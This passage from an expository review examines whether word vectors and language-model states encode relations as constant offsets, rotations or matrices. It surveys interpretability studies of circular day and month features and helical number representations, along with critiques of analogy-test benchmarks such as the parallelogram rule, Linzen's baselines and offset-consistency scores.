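where d is the number of coordinates. Exchanging h and t leaves this sum unchanged. DistMult can therefore represent "is married to", but it gives "Ann is a parent of Ben" the same score as "Ben is a parent of Ann".

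Offsets and RotatE's rotations also can't represent the order in which relations are applied. TransE places both the mother of Ann's father and the father of Ann's mother at Ann + father + mother, although one is a grandmother and the other a grandfather. RotatE gives them the same position too, because the order of turns within the same plane doesn't affect the result. General matrices can represent the two differently, because multiplying by A and then by B usually gives a different result from multiplying by B and then by A.

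Designers chose the type of map for these models before training. The models therefore show which maps can express a relation, but not which ones a network learns when its maps aren't restricted to a chosen type.

### Adjectives as matrices

Linguists reached a similar position by studying what phrases mean. In *Nouns are Vectors, Adjectives are Matrices* (2010), Marco Baroni and Roberto Zamparelli proposed that an adjective is a function that turns the meaning of a noun into the meaning of a phrase. If n is the vector for a noun and A is the matrix for an adjective, the vector for the phrase is An. They built vectors for nouns and phrases from counts of neighbouring words, then estimated each adjective's matrix by regression from the noun vectors to the corresponding phrase vectors.

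Suppose that the first coordinate of a vector records size, that "elephant" is (8, 1) and that "mouse" is (2, 1). A matrix for "small" that halves the first coordinate gives (4, 1) for "small elephant" and (1, 1) for "small mouse". The elephant moves by (−4, 0) and the mouse by (−1, 0), so "small" has a shared direction but no constant offset. In general the adjective moves a noun by

An − n = (A − I)n

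where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The move can differ in direction as well as length. A single matrix for "red" could change the coordinates for paint in "red car" and those for grapes in "red wine".

A matrix still can't change each noun's vector in an arbitrary way. If the vector for "house" happened to lie halfway between those for "cottage" and "barn", then "green house" would have to lie halfway between "green cottage" and "green barn". But as with affine maps, a matrix's good fit to the phrases used to estimate it is weak evidence that the matrix is right.

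### Days and months on circles

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues presented evidence that language models use such arrangements. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rewrite each of a model's internal states as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions, rebuilt the model's states from one group at a time, and looked at the shapes the resulting points formed.

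In GPT-2, days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle, in the correct order. Days and months did the same in Mistral 7B. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components (the directions in which the points vary most, in descending order). The first component corresponded to intensity and determined the radius, so the overall shape was closer to a cone.

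Any two one-dimensional features can be plotted together in a plane, so the researchers needed a test for features that are truly two-dimensional. A feature passed only if no rotation and shift of the axes could split it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude would fail if they varied independently, while points on a circle pass because one coordinate nearly determines the other. The researchers ranked 1,000 groups from GPT-2 by approximate versions of this test, and days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th.

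To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. For each layer, they then fitted a linear map from the five leading principal components of the day's internal state to the point

(cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7)

where k is the number of the day. They moved this point to the position of another day, set the rest of the state to its average, and checked whether the answer changed to match the new day. In early layers, this had almost the same effect as replacing the whole state with one from a prompt about the new day. When they tried points elsewhere in the plane, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

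A map with five inputs has a lot of freedom when it only has to fit seven days, but a check on Mistral instead used the plane that the autoencoder had found. After an intervention on this plane in layer 8, the new answer scored 2.01 higher than the old one on average, compared with 2.58 higher for a map fitted to that layer. In layer 6, the map from layer 8 had almost no effect, but the autoencoder's plane still gave a difference of 2.32.

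These interventions show that the models read the day from its position in the plane, but not that they compute the answer by rotating that position. GPT-2 also has the circles, yet it correctly answered only 8 questions about days and 10 about months, about as many as guessing would give.

### Numbers on spirals

Numbers combine a rotation with an offset. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and modelled the internal state for a number a from 0 to 99 as

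f(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …]

with one cosine and one sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C places these nine quantities in the model's embedding space. The first term is a straight line, and each period adds a circle. With a single circle, the points would form a spiral staircase, or helix.

Adding 1 to the number a moves its point a fixed distance along the line and turns it by 180°, 72°, 36° and 3.6° on the four circles. The 180° turn switches between even and odd, and the 36° turn moves to the next final digit. Adding 1 is therefore the same affine map for every number, but it isn't a constant offset, because the displacement on each circle depends on the starting point.

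The researchers chose the periods after finding strong repetition every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in GPT-J's states, and included 100 partly because our number system has base 10. They then tested the formula by intervention. While the model worked on one sum, they replaced the state of its first number with the fitted point for another number and recorded how much the score of the answer for that other number rose. The table gives the largest effect in any layer for several kinds of problem, as a percentage of the largest effect of copying in the other number's whole state. The three columns on the right use the full formula, the formula without its straight line, and powers of a such as a² and a³:

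| Problem | Nine principal components | Line and circles | Circles only | Powers of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 74% | 86% | 82% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 83% | 95% | 88% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 96% | 83% | 78% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 85% | 66% | 62% | 62% |
| x − a = 0, find x | 71% | 68% | 65% | 44% |

The formula captured most of what the model needs for addition and subtraction, and nearly all of that came from the circles. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no causal effect. For the other three problems, nine principal components did better than the formula, so the states probably contain structure that the formula doesn't capture.

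Kantamneni and Tegmark also argued that the models add by rotation, with a method called the Clock algorithm. It relies on the rule

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and its counterpart for sines, which together turn the point for one number by the angle of the other. In their account of GPT-J, attention layers copy both numbers to the end of the prompt, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 construct the point for a + b, and later layers read the answer from it. The state at the end of the prompt did fit the formula for a + b well. But any method that writes its answer in this format would produce the same fit, so the result is better evidence for the format than for the method. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had argued in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with many separate rules of thumb in individual neurons.

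### Whether models calculate by turning the circle

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by addition rather than rotation. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. A rotation would instead turn the August point halfway round the circle of months.

They located the parts of the model's state that carry the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer. The model combined the two inputs in layer 18, at the end of the prompt, but the answer did not form a circle there until layers 22 to 25. When they copied the part that carries the answer from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied it from a question about months into a sum, the model gave the expected number in over 60% of cases, if answers exactly 100 too large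 also count as correct.

The numbers 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but the copied states produced different numbers, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a month. It could also calculate the sum correctly and still name the wrong month. It got "twenty months after October" wrong, but copying the state into an addition problem showed that it had calculated 30.

This result doesn't conflict with the interventions on the circle of days, which changed the starting day. A model could read the starting day from a circle, convert it to a number and add as usual. Rotations may still play a part in the addition. Feucht and colleagues found that the model represents the sums on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, even for questions about months and days, and traced much of the computation to 28 neurons that the model also uses for plain addition. But these are the circles of base-10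 numbers, not those of the seven-day week or the twelve-month year.

### The same numbers in different tasks

The experiments on circles mostly concern changes from one value to another. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, studied what happens to a whole set of values when the context changes. They compared how four language models represent the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic, order and other properties of numbers. For each task they wrote five sentences, such as "I have a total of 3 apples" and "The number after two is three".

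The arrangement of the numbers was similar in every task. When one task's average embeddings were rotated, shifted and uniformly scaled to match another's as closely as possible, the mean remaining mismatch was about 0.010, where 0 is a perfect fit. Shuffling the numbers raised it to between 0.077 and 0.273.

But the arrangements lay in different subspaces. In Qwen2.5-Math, a model trained further on mathematical text, the main directions of variation in one task usually captured less than 20% of the variation in another. The highest values, 36% to 42%, were for the tasks of finding the next and previous numbers. If changing the task added a constant offset to every number, the numbers would vary in the same directions in both tasks. The low overlap suggests that changing the task rotates the arrangement into other dimensions, so the offset from 3 to 4 would differ between tasks.

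Some of the difference may come from the wording, since the overlap was calculated from individual sentences rather than averages. The same caution applies to a test of linear maps between tasks. Hu and colleagues found linear combinations of the embeddings in each pair of tasks that typically had correlations of 0.80 to 0.90, but correlations can be that high by chance with only five sentences for each number. The rotation test is stronger evidence for a shared arrangement, because the fit was better than with shuffled numbers.

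### How a circle can consist of constant offsets

A circle of days does not by itself require the offsets to vary with context. Suppose that the embedding of a day in a context is the sum of a vector for the day and a vector for the context, as in an additive decomposition. The seven day vectors can lie on a circle in the first two dimensions, with Monday at (1, 0, 0). If "last" adds (0.5, 0, 1) to every day, three of the days have these embeddings:

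| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra word | (1, 0, 0) | (0.62, 0.78, 0) | (−0.22, 0.97, 0) |
| With "last" | (1.5, 0, 1) | (1.12, 0.78, 1) | (0.28, 0.97, 1) |

In both rows, going from Monday to Tuesday adds (−0.38, 0.78, 0), and going from Tuesday to Wednesday adds (−0.84, 0.19, 0). Each change has its own offset, which is constant across contexts. We can correctly use a rotation to describe how the seven day vectors relate to each other and offsets to describe what happens when one day replaces another in a sentence.

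An additional condition is needed for one map to serve as "next day" in every context. Turning the first two coordinates by 51.4° takes Monday to Tuesday, but takes "last Monday" to (0.93, 1.17, 1), which is not "last Tuesday". The correct map first subtracts the contribution of "last", then turns the point, and then adds the contribution back:

(x, y, z) → turn (x − z/2, y) by 51.4°, add z/2 to the first coordinate, and keep z

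This map is linear, and it works because the third coordinate indicates how much "last" has contributed. If "last" added (0.5, 0, 0) instead, the offsets would still be constant, but no affine map could work in both rows. To get the days right without "last", the map must rotate the whole plane about the origin, so it would also rotate the contribution of "last" instead of leaving it unchanged. Constant offsets for each pair of days therefore don't guarantee a single map for "next day".

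In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) looked for this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. They took 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each ending with a weekday, and made six more versions of each by replacing that day with the others. In the plane of the circle, the points for the same weekday were typically 0.65 circle radii from their average. The researchers then subtracted the average of each excerpt's seven versions from each version, which removes any shift that the context gives to all the days. The typical distance fell to 0.23 radii. If the context had moved the seven days independently, the distance would have fallen only to about 0.60.

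The circle also kept its orientation. Context mostly moved it as a whole, as an additive decomposition requires, but also changed its size somewhat, and individual days still deviated from this pattern. If the remaining deviations of neighbouring days are unrelated, the offset between those days typically differs from its average by about a third of a radius, while the days themselves are 0.90 radii apart.

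The same study casts doubt on the idea that a small rotation around the circle represents a small amount of time. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" shifts a weekday towards the day before and "very late" towards the day after. Gupta and colleagues also found such shifts, but those for clock times were at most 6.3°, whereas neighbouring days are between 44° and 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving a day halfway to its neighbour changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. In this model, only the seven positions on the circle seem to have meaning, so the relevant maps are whole steps between days rather than rotations of any size.

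### Disentanglement as separate linear maps

In 2018, Irina Higgins and colleagues proposed a definition that makes the link between maps and offsets precise. They began with transformations that change one aspect of the world and leave the others alone, such as changing an object's colour without moving it. As Trager and colleagues restate the definition, a linearly disentangled representation must match every such transformation of the input with an invertible linear map of the embedding space. The space must also split into separate subspaces, one for each concept, so that changing a concept affects only the part of the embedding in its own subspace.

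Subspaces are "separate" if every embedding splits into one part per subspace in exactly one way. They don't have to be at right angles. In the example with "last", the plane of the days and the line through (0.5, 0, 1) are separate.

A short argument shows that this definition implies constant offsets. Write each embedding as the sum of its parts in the subspaces:

f(colour, object) = p + q

Here p is the part of the embedding in the colour subspace and q is the part in the object subspace. Changing the colour affects only p, so q depends only on the object. Likewise, p depends only on the colour. The embedding therefore decomposes additively into a colour vector and an object vector. This holds even if the maps are rotations, provided that they can turn any value of a concept into any other.

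Trager and colleagues proved this for transformations that rearrange each concept's values in any way, such as swapping red and blue while keeping green. They also proved the converse when the embeddings span as many dimensions as an additive decomposition allows, which is 1 + (n − 1) + (m − 1) for two concepts with n and m values. In that case, the only linear relation among the vectors for a concept's values, measured from their average, is that they sum to zero. Rearranging the vectors doesn't change their sum, so a linear map can carry out any rearrangement.

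Seven days on a circle don't meet the condition, because their vectors span only two of a possible six dimensions. No linear map can swap Monday and Tuesday while leaving the other five days in place, because a map that leaves those five points in place leaves the whole plane in place. If the days form a regular heptagon, linear maps can produce only 14 of the 5,040 possible rearrangements, seven by rotation and seven by reflection.

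In six dimensions, by contrast, all 5,040 rearrangements of the days correspond to linear maps. One of these maps takes each day to the next, but others follow arbitrary orders. The existence of a linear "next day" map is therefore uninformative when the vectors span all six dimensions. Finding the days in calendar order on a circle is much more informative, because few of the possible orders match the calendar.

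### What remains in dispute

One disagreement is whether a single operator works for all the values of a concept. On the offset view, a network could store seven positions for the days without having a general operation for "next", whereas on the rotation view it would apply the same turn to any day. The positions are the same in both cases, so deciding between the views requires evidence about how the network calculates. The finding that Llama 3.1 8B converts months to numbers counts against the idea that it turns the circle of months. The spirals are better evidence for a shared operation, since the model may add by turning several circles at once. The language models in these experiments have at most about eight billion parameters, and larger models may work differently.

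The other disagreement is whether the effect of a change depends on the other concepts present. Under the constant-offset claim it does not, and the argument from disentanglement shows that the same is true of rotations in separate subspaces. The effect does depend on other concepts when adjectives are represented as matrices, because the same adjective can move two nouns in different directions. Experiments can distinguish these cases by measuring whether the offset between two fixed values stays the same across contexts. It stays nearly the same for weekdays in web text, but the study of numbers suggests that it changes with the task.

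Uncertainty about a day gives a clearer case of dependence. Gupta and colleagues used sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and varied how strongly the wording favoured one day. As the wording became more balanced, the model's state moved towards the centre of the circle, along the line from the centre to one of the two days. At an even split, it was 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence was certain. In the coordinates of the example above, a 23% reduction moves Monday by (−0.23, 0) and Tuesday by (−0.14, −0.18). Within this plane, a single scaling describes the effect of uncertainty for every day, while no constant offset or shared direction does.

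Scaling may also explain how some recurrent networks record order. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Róbert Csordás and colleagues found that networks represented a symbol's position in a sequence by concentric layers. If the symbol determines a vector's direction and its position determines the length, moving the symbol to the next position multiplies its vector by a fixed number, but the offset is different for every symbol.

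## What a correct answer to an analogy question shows

The most commonly cited evidence for constant offsets is the accuracy of the parallelogram rule on analogy questions. But the rule can find the right word even when the two offsets are far from parallel, because related words tend to lie close together. Since 2014, critics have studied how much of the accuracy comes from this closeness, and some have measured the offsets directly. These measurements show regularities, mainly for grammatical relations, but the offsets are much less alike than the best test scores suggest.

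### The standard test

Each question has the form "a is to a* as b is to ?", and the only correct answer is a fourth word, b*. In "man is to woman as king is to ?", b* is "queen". The rule selects the word in the vocabulary with the highest cosine similarity to a* − a + b, excluding a, a* and b. In a typical experiment, from *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014), the vocabulary had about 190,000 words, so guessing would almost never succeed.

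Most studies use the Google set, a collection of 19,544 questions that Mikolov and colleagues released in 2013. It covers 14 relations, such as those between capitals and countries or between adjectives and their comparatives. The questions for each relation combine every word pair with every other pair. A relation with 23 word pairs therefore gives 23 × 22 = 506 questions, so the set contains far fewer independent tests than questions.

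### Three similarities in place of an offset

Levy and Goldberg proved that the rule can be applied without computing any offset. Suppose that all word vectors have length 1, so that the cosine of two word vectors is simply their inner product. For any candidate d,

cos(d, a* − a + b) = d · (a* − a + b) / ‖a* − a + b‖

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Multiplying out the numerator shows that the rule picks the word d with the largest value of

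cos(d, a*) − cos(d, a) + cos(d, b)

"Queen" can be the answer because it is similar to "woman" and "king" and less similar to "man". Each of these three similarities is an ordinary similarity between two words, and a large value for one of them can decide the result.

The question "London is to England as Baghdad is to ?" shows how this can go wrong. Levy and Goldberg used vectors that list a word's PMI with each of its possible neighbours, with negative values set to zero. The scores of the correct answer and of Mosul, a large Iraqi city, were

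Iraq: 0.049 − 0.038 + 0.206 = 0.217

Mosul: 0.031 − 0.031 + 0.244 = 0.244

Iraq is more similar to England, as both are countries, but Mosul's greater similarity to Baghdad outweighs this. Levy and Goldberg therefore proposed multiplying the similarities instead of adding them:

cos(d, a*) × cos(d, b) / (cos(d, a) + 0.001)

With the product rule, Iraq now scores 0.259 and Mosul 0.236. On the Google set, the rule raised accuracy from 45.1% to 68.2% for these vectors and from 62.7% to 66.7% for word2vec. The product rule doesn't correspond to adding a vector, so its higher accuracy isn't additional evidence for offsets.

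Another rule uses only direction, choosing the word d for which d − b is most nearly parallel to a* − a. With word2vec vectors, its accuracy on the Google set was only 14.5%. Many feminine words may lie in roughly the same direction from "king" as "woman" does from "man", and most of them have nothing to do with royalty.

The direction rule scored higher than the parallelogram rule, 44.8% to 38.5%, on a different task, ranking a short list of word pairs by how well they fit a relation. The words in each pair were already related, so closeness was less useful. The directions of offsets therefore contain some information about relations, but too little to pick one word from a whole vocabulary.

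### A correct answer with offsets 72° apart

A small example shows how little a correct answer requires. Let

a = (1, 0), a* = (1, 0.2), b = (0, 1), b* = (0.3, 1.1)

The offsets are a* − a = (0, 0.2) and b* − b = (0.3, 0.1). Their cosine similarity is 0.32, so they are about 72° apart. The rule computes the point (0, 1.2), which has a cosine similarity of 1 with b and 0.96 with b*. The nearest word is therefore b, but the rule excludes it, so the answer is b* unless another word is closer in direction to (0, 1.2).

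Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, separated the part of the score that depends on the agreement between the offsets. Let o_a = a* − a and o_b = b* − b. Apart from a scaling factor, the score of the correct answer is

(b + o_a) · b* = b · b* + o_a · b + o_a · o_b

Only the term o_a · o_b compares the two offsets. In the example, that term is 0.02 and the other two are 1.1 and 0.2, so it contributes less than 2% of the total.

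Fournier and colleagues calculated the same terms for real word2vec vectors, using the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka released in 2016. BATS has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. The average agreement between offsets was positive for every relation, but almost always smaller than the similarity term for b and b*.

### Baselines that ignore the offset

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured how many questions can be answered without the offset. He used three word2vec models, trained on the same web pages and Wikipedia articles but with different windows of neighbouring words. One of his baselines always picks the nearest neighbour of b. Another ignores a and picks the word nearest to a* + b. In terms of Levy and Goldberg's formula, the nearest-neighbour baseline keeps only cos(d, b), while the other keeps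 cos(d, a*) + cos(d, b). These are the average accuracies on the Google set, with the baselines calculated from the differences that Linzen reported:

| Window on each side | Parallelogram rule | Nearest to a* + b | Nearest to b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 53% | 12% | 11% |
| 5 words | 60% | 31% | 24% |
| 10 words | 58% | 32% | 25% |

The full rule did much better than either baseline, so closeness to b doesn't explain most of its success. But the model with the smallest window had the lowest accuracy and the largest advantage over the baselines. A higher test score therefore doesn't mean a model's offsets are more consistent.

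The results also depended on the relation. For plurals, the nearest neighbour of b was correct 70% of the time, and even moving in the wrong direction, to b − (a* − a), gave the correct answer 45% of the time. The baselines did poorly on superlatives, so a correct superlative, such as "worst", is better evidence of an offset than a correct plural.

Linzen also reversed the questions, so that "Athens is to Greece" became "Greece is to Athens". If the offsets are equal, the rule gives exactly the target word's vector in both directions. If they differ, it misses by o_a − o_b in one direction and by o_b − o_a in the other, and these errors have the same length. Any difference in accuracy must therefore come mainly from which other words have vectors near the two targets.

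Accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average. It fell from 90% to 53% for well-known capitals and their countries, and from 69% to 17% for American cities and their states. The second drop is easy to understand, because each city has one state but each state has many cities. Across the 14 relations, changes in the rule's accuracy correlated at 0.72 with changes in the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour baseline.

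In *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) found that the rule's accuracy in both GloVe and word2vec depends on how close b* is to b, and that two more accurate methods had the same weakness. They concluded that offsets are a poor model of how word vectors represent relations and that analogy questions are a poor benchmark. Their evidence supports the second conclusion better than the first, because a flawed test can't show that the offsets are irregular.

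### What happens when the question words are allowed

When Linzen allowed the words in the question as answers, the nearest word to a* − a + b was b in 93% of cases and a* in 5%, so the correct answer, b*, could have been nearest in at most 2%. *Deconstructing Word Embedding Models* (Varma, 2019) describes a similar result for BATS, where b was the most common answer and b* was as rare as a.

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, repeated the comparison with word2vec vectors trained on Google News. Allowing the question words as answers cut the accuracy of the parallelogram rule on the Google set from 74% to 21%, and that of the product rule from 75% to 47%. Typical errors were "man is to king as woman is to king" and "short is to shorter as new is to new".

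A short calculation explains why b so often comes first. For vectors of length 1, b · o_b = −‖o_b‖² / 2. The point b + o_a is closer in direction to b* than to b when (b + o_a) · o_b is positive, which means that

o_a · o_b > ‖o_b‖² / 2

If the offsets are equally long, this condition holds only when they are less than 60° apart, so a correct answer with the question words allowed shows that the offsets point in fairly similar directions. The usual test, which excludes b, does not require this condition to hold.

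The rule returns b because the offsets differ too much in direction, not because they are too short to move the point away from b. Fournier and colleagues ruled out short offsets as the cause in word2vec, where the offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves. Even so, b and b* can be close neighbours. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.5 are a distance of 1 apart, while unrelated vectors of that length in a space of several hundred dimensions are typically about 1.4 apart.

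The four words in an analogy aren't always different. The past tense of "split" is "split", and the capital of Singapore is Singapore. The standard rule of excluding the question words is reasonable if all four words must differ, but it makes some BATS questions impossible to answer correctly because their correct answer is one of the question words.

Excluding the question words from the possible answers has also distorted research on social bias. In the Google News vectors, the rule completes "he is to doctor as she is to ?" with "nurse", which researchers have often cited as a sign of sexism. When Nissim and colleagues allowed the question words, the answer was "doctor". They stress that word vectors do contain human biases, as other methods show, but argue that this kind of analogy is poor evidence of them.

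Choosing which answers to report is another problem. In the first version of a 2019 paper, Manzini and colleagues accidentally reversed their questions but still found answers that seemed to confirm the expected biases. They had looked through the highest-ranked words for each question instead of always taking the first. In a later version, one reported answer had an average rank of 7,172.

### Measuring the offsets directly

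Fournier and colleagues tested whether word vectors contain regular offsets by measuring the angles between offsets, without using the analogy test. Their "offset concentration score" is the average cosine similarity between the offsets of different word pairs in the same relation. It is 1 if all the offsets point in the same direction and about 0 if their directions are unrelated.

A positive cosine similarity between offsets does not prove that they represent the relation. Suppose that France is at (0, 1), China at (0, −1), Paris at (3, 1) and Beijing at (3, −1). The offsets from each country to its own capital are both (3, 0). If we swap the capitals, the offsets become (3, −2) and (3, 2), which still have a cosine similarity of 0.38. If the capitals were 10 units from the countries instead of 3, the swapped offsets would have a similarity of 0.92. The swapped offsets are partly parallel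 because countries form one group and capitals another.

Fournier and colleagues therefore compared correct pairs with shuffled ones, such as France with Beijing. Their "pairing consistency score" is the probability that two offsets from correct pairs are more nearly parallel than two offsets from shuffled pairs. A score of 0.5 means that the correct pairing makes no difference. The results for word2vec on BATS were:

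| Type of relation | Average cosine, correct pairs | Average cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (plurals, verb forms) | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivation (prefixes, suffixes) | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic (capitals, animal sounds) | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Lexicographic (synonyms, antonyms) | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Inflection has by far the clearest regularities, but even its cosine of 0.295 corresponds to an angle of 73°, about the same as in the worked example. For encyclopedic relations, the offsets of shuffled pairs are almost as parallel as those of correct pairs, so most of the agreement between correct pairs comes from the separation between groups of words, such as countries and capitals.

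These scores also rank models differently from the standard analogy test. Numberbatch, which combines word vectors with a database of general knowledge, had a higher pairing consistency than word2vec for all four types of relation, with a score of 0.924 for inflection. On the standard test it did worse than word2vec for all four, with 36.0% accuracy for inflection against word2vec's 68.6%. So the test can also underestimate how regular a model's offsets are.

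Both scores ignore length, so even a perfect result would support only a shared direction.

Schluter (2018), in *The Word Analogy Testing Caveat*, warned against using plots of the first two or three principal components of word vectors as evidence for analogies. Suppose that two offsets in a 300-dimensional space are both (1, 0) in the two plotted dimensions, and that each of their other 298 coordinates is 0.2 or −0.2, chosen at random separately for each offset. The offsets look identical in the plot, but their cosine similarity is typically about 0.08, so they are almost perpendicular.

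Schluter also argued that the standard ways of testing analogies distort the results even if the regularities exist, and that the assumptions behind the embeddings give no reason to expect such regularities. The second argument is weaker when a relation changes the frequencies of neighbouring words by nearly the same factors in every word pair, because parallel offsets then follow from the text.

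### Why GloVe's accuracy fell from 75% to under 30%

Lee and colleagues cite accuracies for GloVe of 75% on the original Google analogy questions and under 30% on BATS, while Varma gives over 80% and 28%. Much of the difference comes from the choice of relations. About 37% of the Google questions involve inflection and another 26% involve capitals. Only 9% involve derivation with "un-" or "-ly", and none involve synonyms.

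BATS gives equal weight to its four types of relation. Fournier and colleagues measured GloVe's accuracy at 64.5% for inflection, 28.1% for encyclopedic relations, 16.7% for derivation and 8.0% for lexicographic relations. These average 29.3%. On inflection alone, GloVe's accuracy isn't far below its original score.

The very low accuracy for synonyms and antonyms is unsurprising, because these relations are symmetric and no single offset except zero can represent a symmetric relation. If a list puts "hot" before "cold" but "dark" before "bright", any common direction from one end of a scale to the other will partly cancel out.

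Offsets work much better for some encyclopedic relations than for others. In Levy and Goldberg's experiments with word2vec and the product rule, accuracy was 90.5% for well-known capitals but 14.6% for currencies. The large number of questions about capitals therefore made offsets look better at capturing factual knowledge in general than they are.

Pairing consistency gives a different order for GloVe, with 0.860 for inflection, 0.710 for derivation, 0.623 for encyclopedic relations and 0.550 for lexicographic ones. By this measure, derivation is more regular than encyclopedic relations, even though GloVe's accuracy on it is lower. GloVe's low accuracy on a type of relation therefore doesn't directly measure how irregular the offsets for that type are.

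### What survives the criticism

Despite these criticisms, there is still evidence that the offsets are real. All six sets of vectors that Fournier and colleagues tested had pairing consistency above 0.5 for every type of relation, though some were barely above it. Linzen's baselines left 26 to 42 percentage points of accuracy unexplained, so a and a* clearly provide useful information.

If "king" and "queen" differ only in gender, their vectors should be similar in every other respect, so closeness between b and b* isn't always a confounding factor. But closeness isn't evidence for the constant-offset claim, because it is compatible with both that claim and its rivals.

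Another reply is that a single word pair gives a poor estimate of an offset, because the difference between the two word vectors also reflects peculiarities of those words, such as the other meanings of "queen". Averaging the offsets of many pairs reduces the influence of these peculiarities. Varma notes that this method, called 3CosAvg, does significantly better than the usual rule.

We can estimate the benefit from the measurements of inflection. Suppose that the offsets of 50 word pairs have length 1 and an average cosine similarity of ρ = 0.295. The average of 49 of them has a length of

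√(1/49 + (48/49) × 0.295) ≈ 0.556

The remaining offset has an average inner product of 0.295 with the other 49, so its cosine similarity to their average is typically 0.295 / 0.556 ≈ 0.53. The typical angle between two offsets is 73°, but the angle between one offset and the average of the others is about 58°. Averaging makes the offsets' common direction easier to see without making the individual offsets more alike.

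Leaving the tested pair out of the average matters because even if 50 offsets have unrelated directions, each has a cosine similarity of about 0.14 with the average of all 50.

Using many examples can also improve accuracy without an offset. A method called LRCos trains a classifier to recognise the kind of word the question calls for, such as a capital, and combines its output with each candidate word's similarity to b. LRCos also beats the usual rule, which shows that a classifier can identify the category from the word vectors and that related words lie close together.

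### Analogies made by people

Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed the parallelogram as a theory of human reasoning, so researchers have also tested it against people's judgements. Chen and colleagues looked for judgements that no model based on the cosine or distance between difference vectors could reproduce. Both measures are symmetric, meaning that they give the same result whichever word pair comes first.

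Chen and colleagues tested this symmetry by showing 500 comparisons between two word pairs to different people in different orders. The order made a statistically significant difference in 77 cases, about three times the 25 expected by chance. For example, people rated the similarity between "angry : smile" and "exhausted : run" at 4.76 out of 7 on average, but at 2.36 when the order was reversed. Chen and colleagues suggested that people who start with the angry person think of someone who doesn't want to smile, and then see that an exhausted person doesn't want to run. People who start with the exhausted person may think that running causes exhaustion, which has no counterpart in the other pair.

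They also used sets of three pairs, such as "nurse : patient", "mother : baby" and "frog : tadpole". A nurse cares for a patient as a mother cares for a baby, and a baby grows into an adult as a tadpole grows into a frog, but a nurse and a patient are not like a frog and a tadpole. People's judgements violated the triangle inequality, which limits how different the first and last pairs can be if both resemble the middle one. For example, if the middle offset is within 30° of each of the others, those two can be at most 60° apart.

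These results count against a theory in which two words have only one relation. They are compatible with a theory in which caring and growing up have separate offsets, as long as something else selects which offset to use.

In a 2020 study by Peterson, Chen and Griffiths, people completed analogies, and simple heuristics accounted for their answers better than the parallelogram did. The parallelogram still predicted the most common answers fairly well. For the analogy "a is to a* as b is to what?", one of the heuristics picks a word close to b if a is closer to a* than to b, and otherwise picks a word close to a*.

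Liu and colleagues argue that this comparison depends too much on unusual answers. They measured each rule by the average position of people's answers in its ranking of 2.2 million words, and 1% of the answers accounted for half of the parallelogram's average. Near the top of the ranking, the parallelogram did better than the heuristics, but its first choice matched a person's answer only 4.8% of the time.

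They then trained a single transformation of all GloVe vectors to bring known analogies closer to parallelograms, without using word pairs from the test data. The rate of exact matches rose to 9.8% for people and from 6.3% to 13.0% for language models. The correlation between the parallelogram's predictions and people's ratings of the answers rose from 0.16 to 0.24. This supports the idea that people value something like a parallelogram, but the predictions still explain only about 6% of the variation in ratings.

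Language models did better than people on average, mostly because of people's less common answers. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most frequent answers from models and people, no model did significantly better than people, and two did slightly worse. Answers that fitted the parallelogram better still tended to have higher ratings.

None of this shows how a particular network represents concepts. Parallelograms in the internal states of four open language models predicted human ratings much more weakly than those in GloVe did, with standardised coefficients of 0.033 to 0.094, compared with 0.193 for GloVe. A network could also have perfectly constant offsets even if people solved analogies another way.

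The table lists what each kind of evidence can establish about offsets:

| Observation | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer when the question words are excluded | b* is close to the predicted direction | Whether the offsets are parallel |
| A correct answer when they are allowed | The offsets are less than 60° apart, if equally long | Whether their lengths are equal |
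| Higher accuracy than the nearest neighbour of b | a and a* provide useful information | Whether it concerns the relation or only the category of the answer |
| Correct pairs have more parallel offsets than shuffled pairs | The relation has a partly shared direction | How much the lengths vary |
| Averaging over many pairs improves accuracy | The offsets have a common component | How far individual offsets deviate from it |
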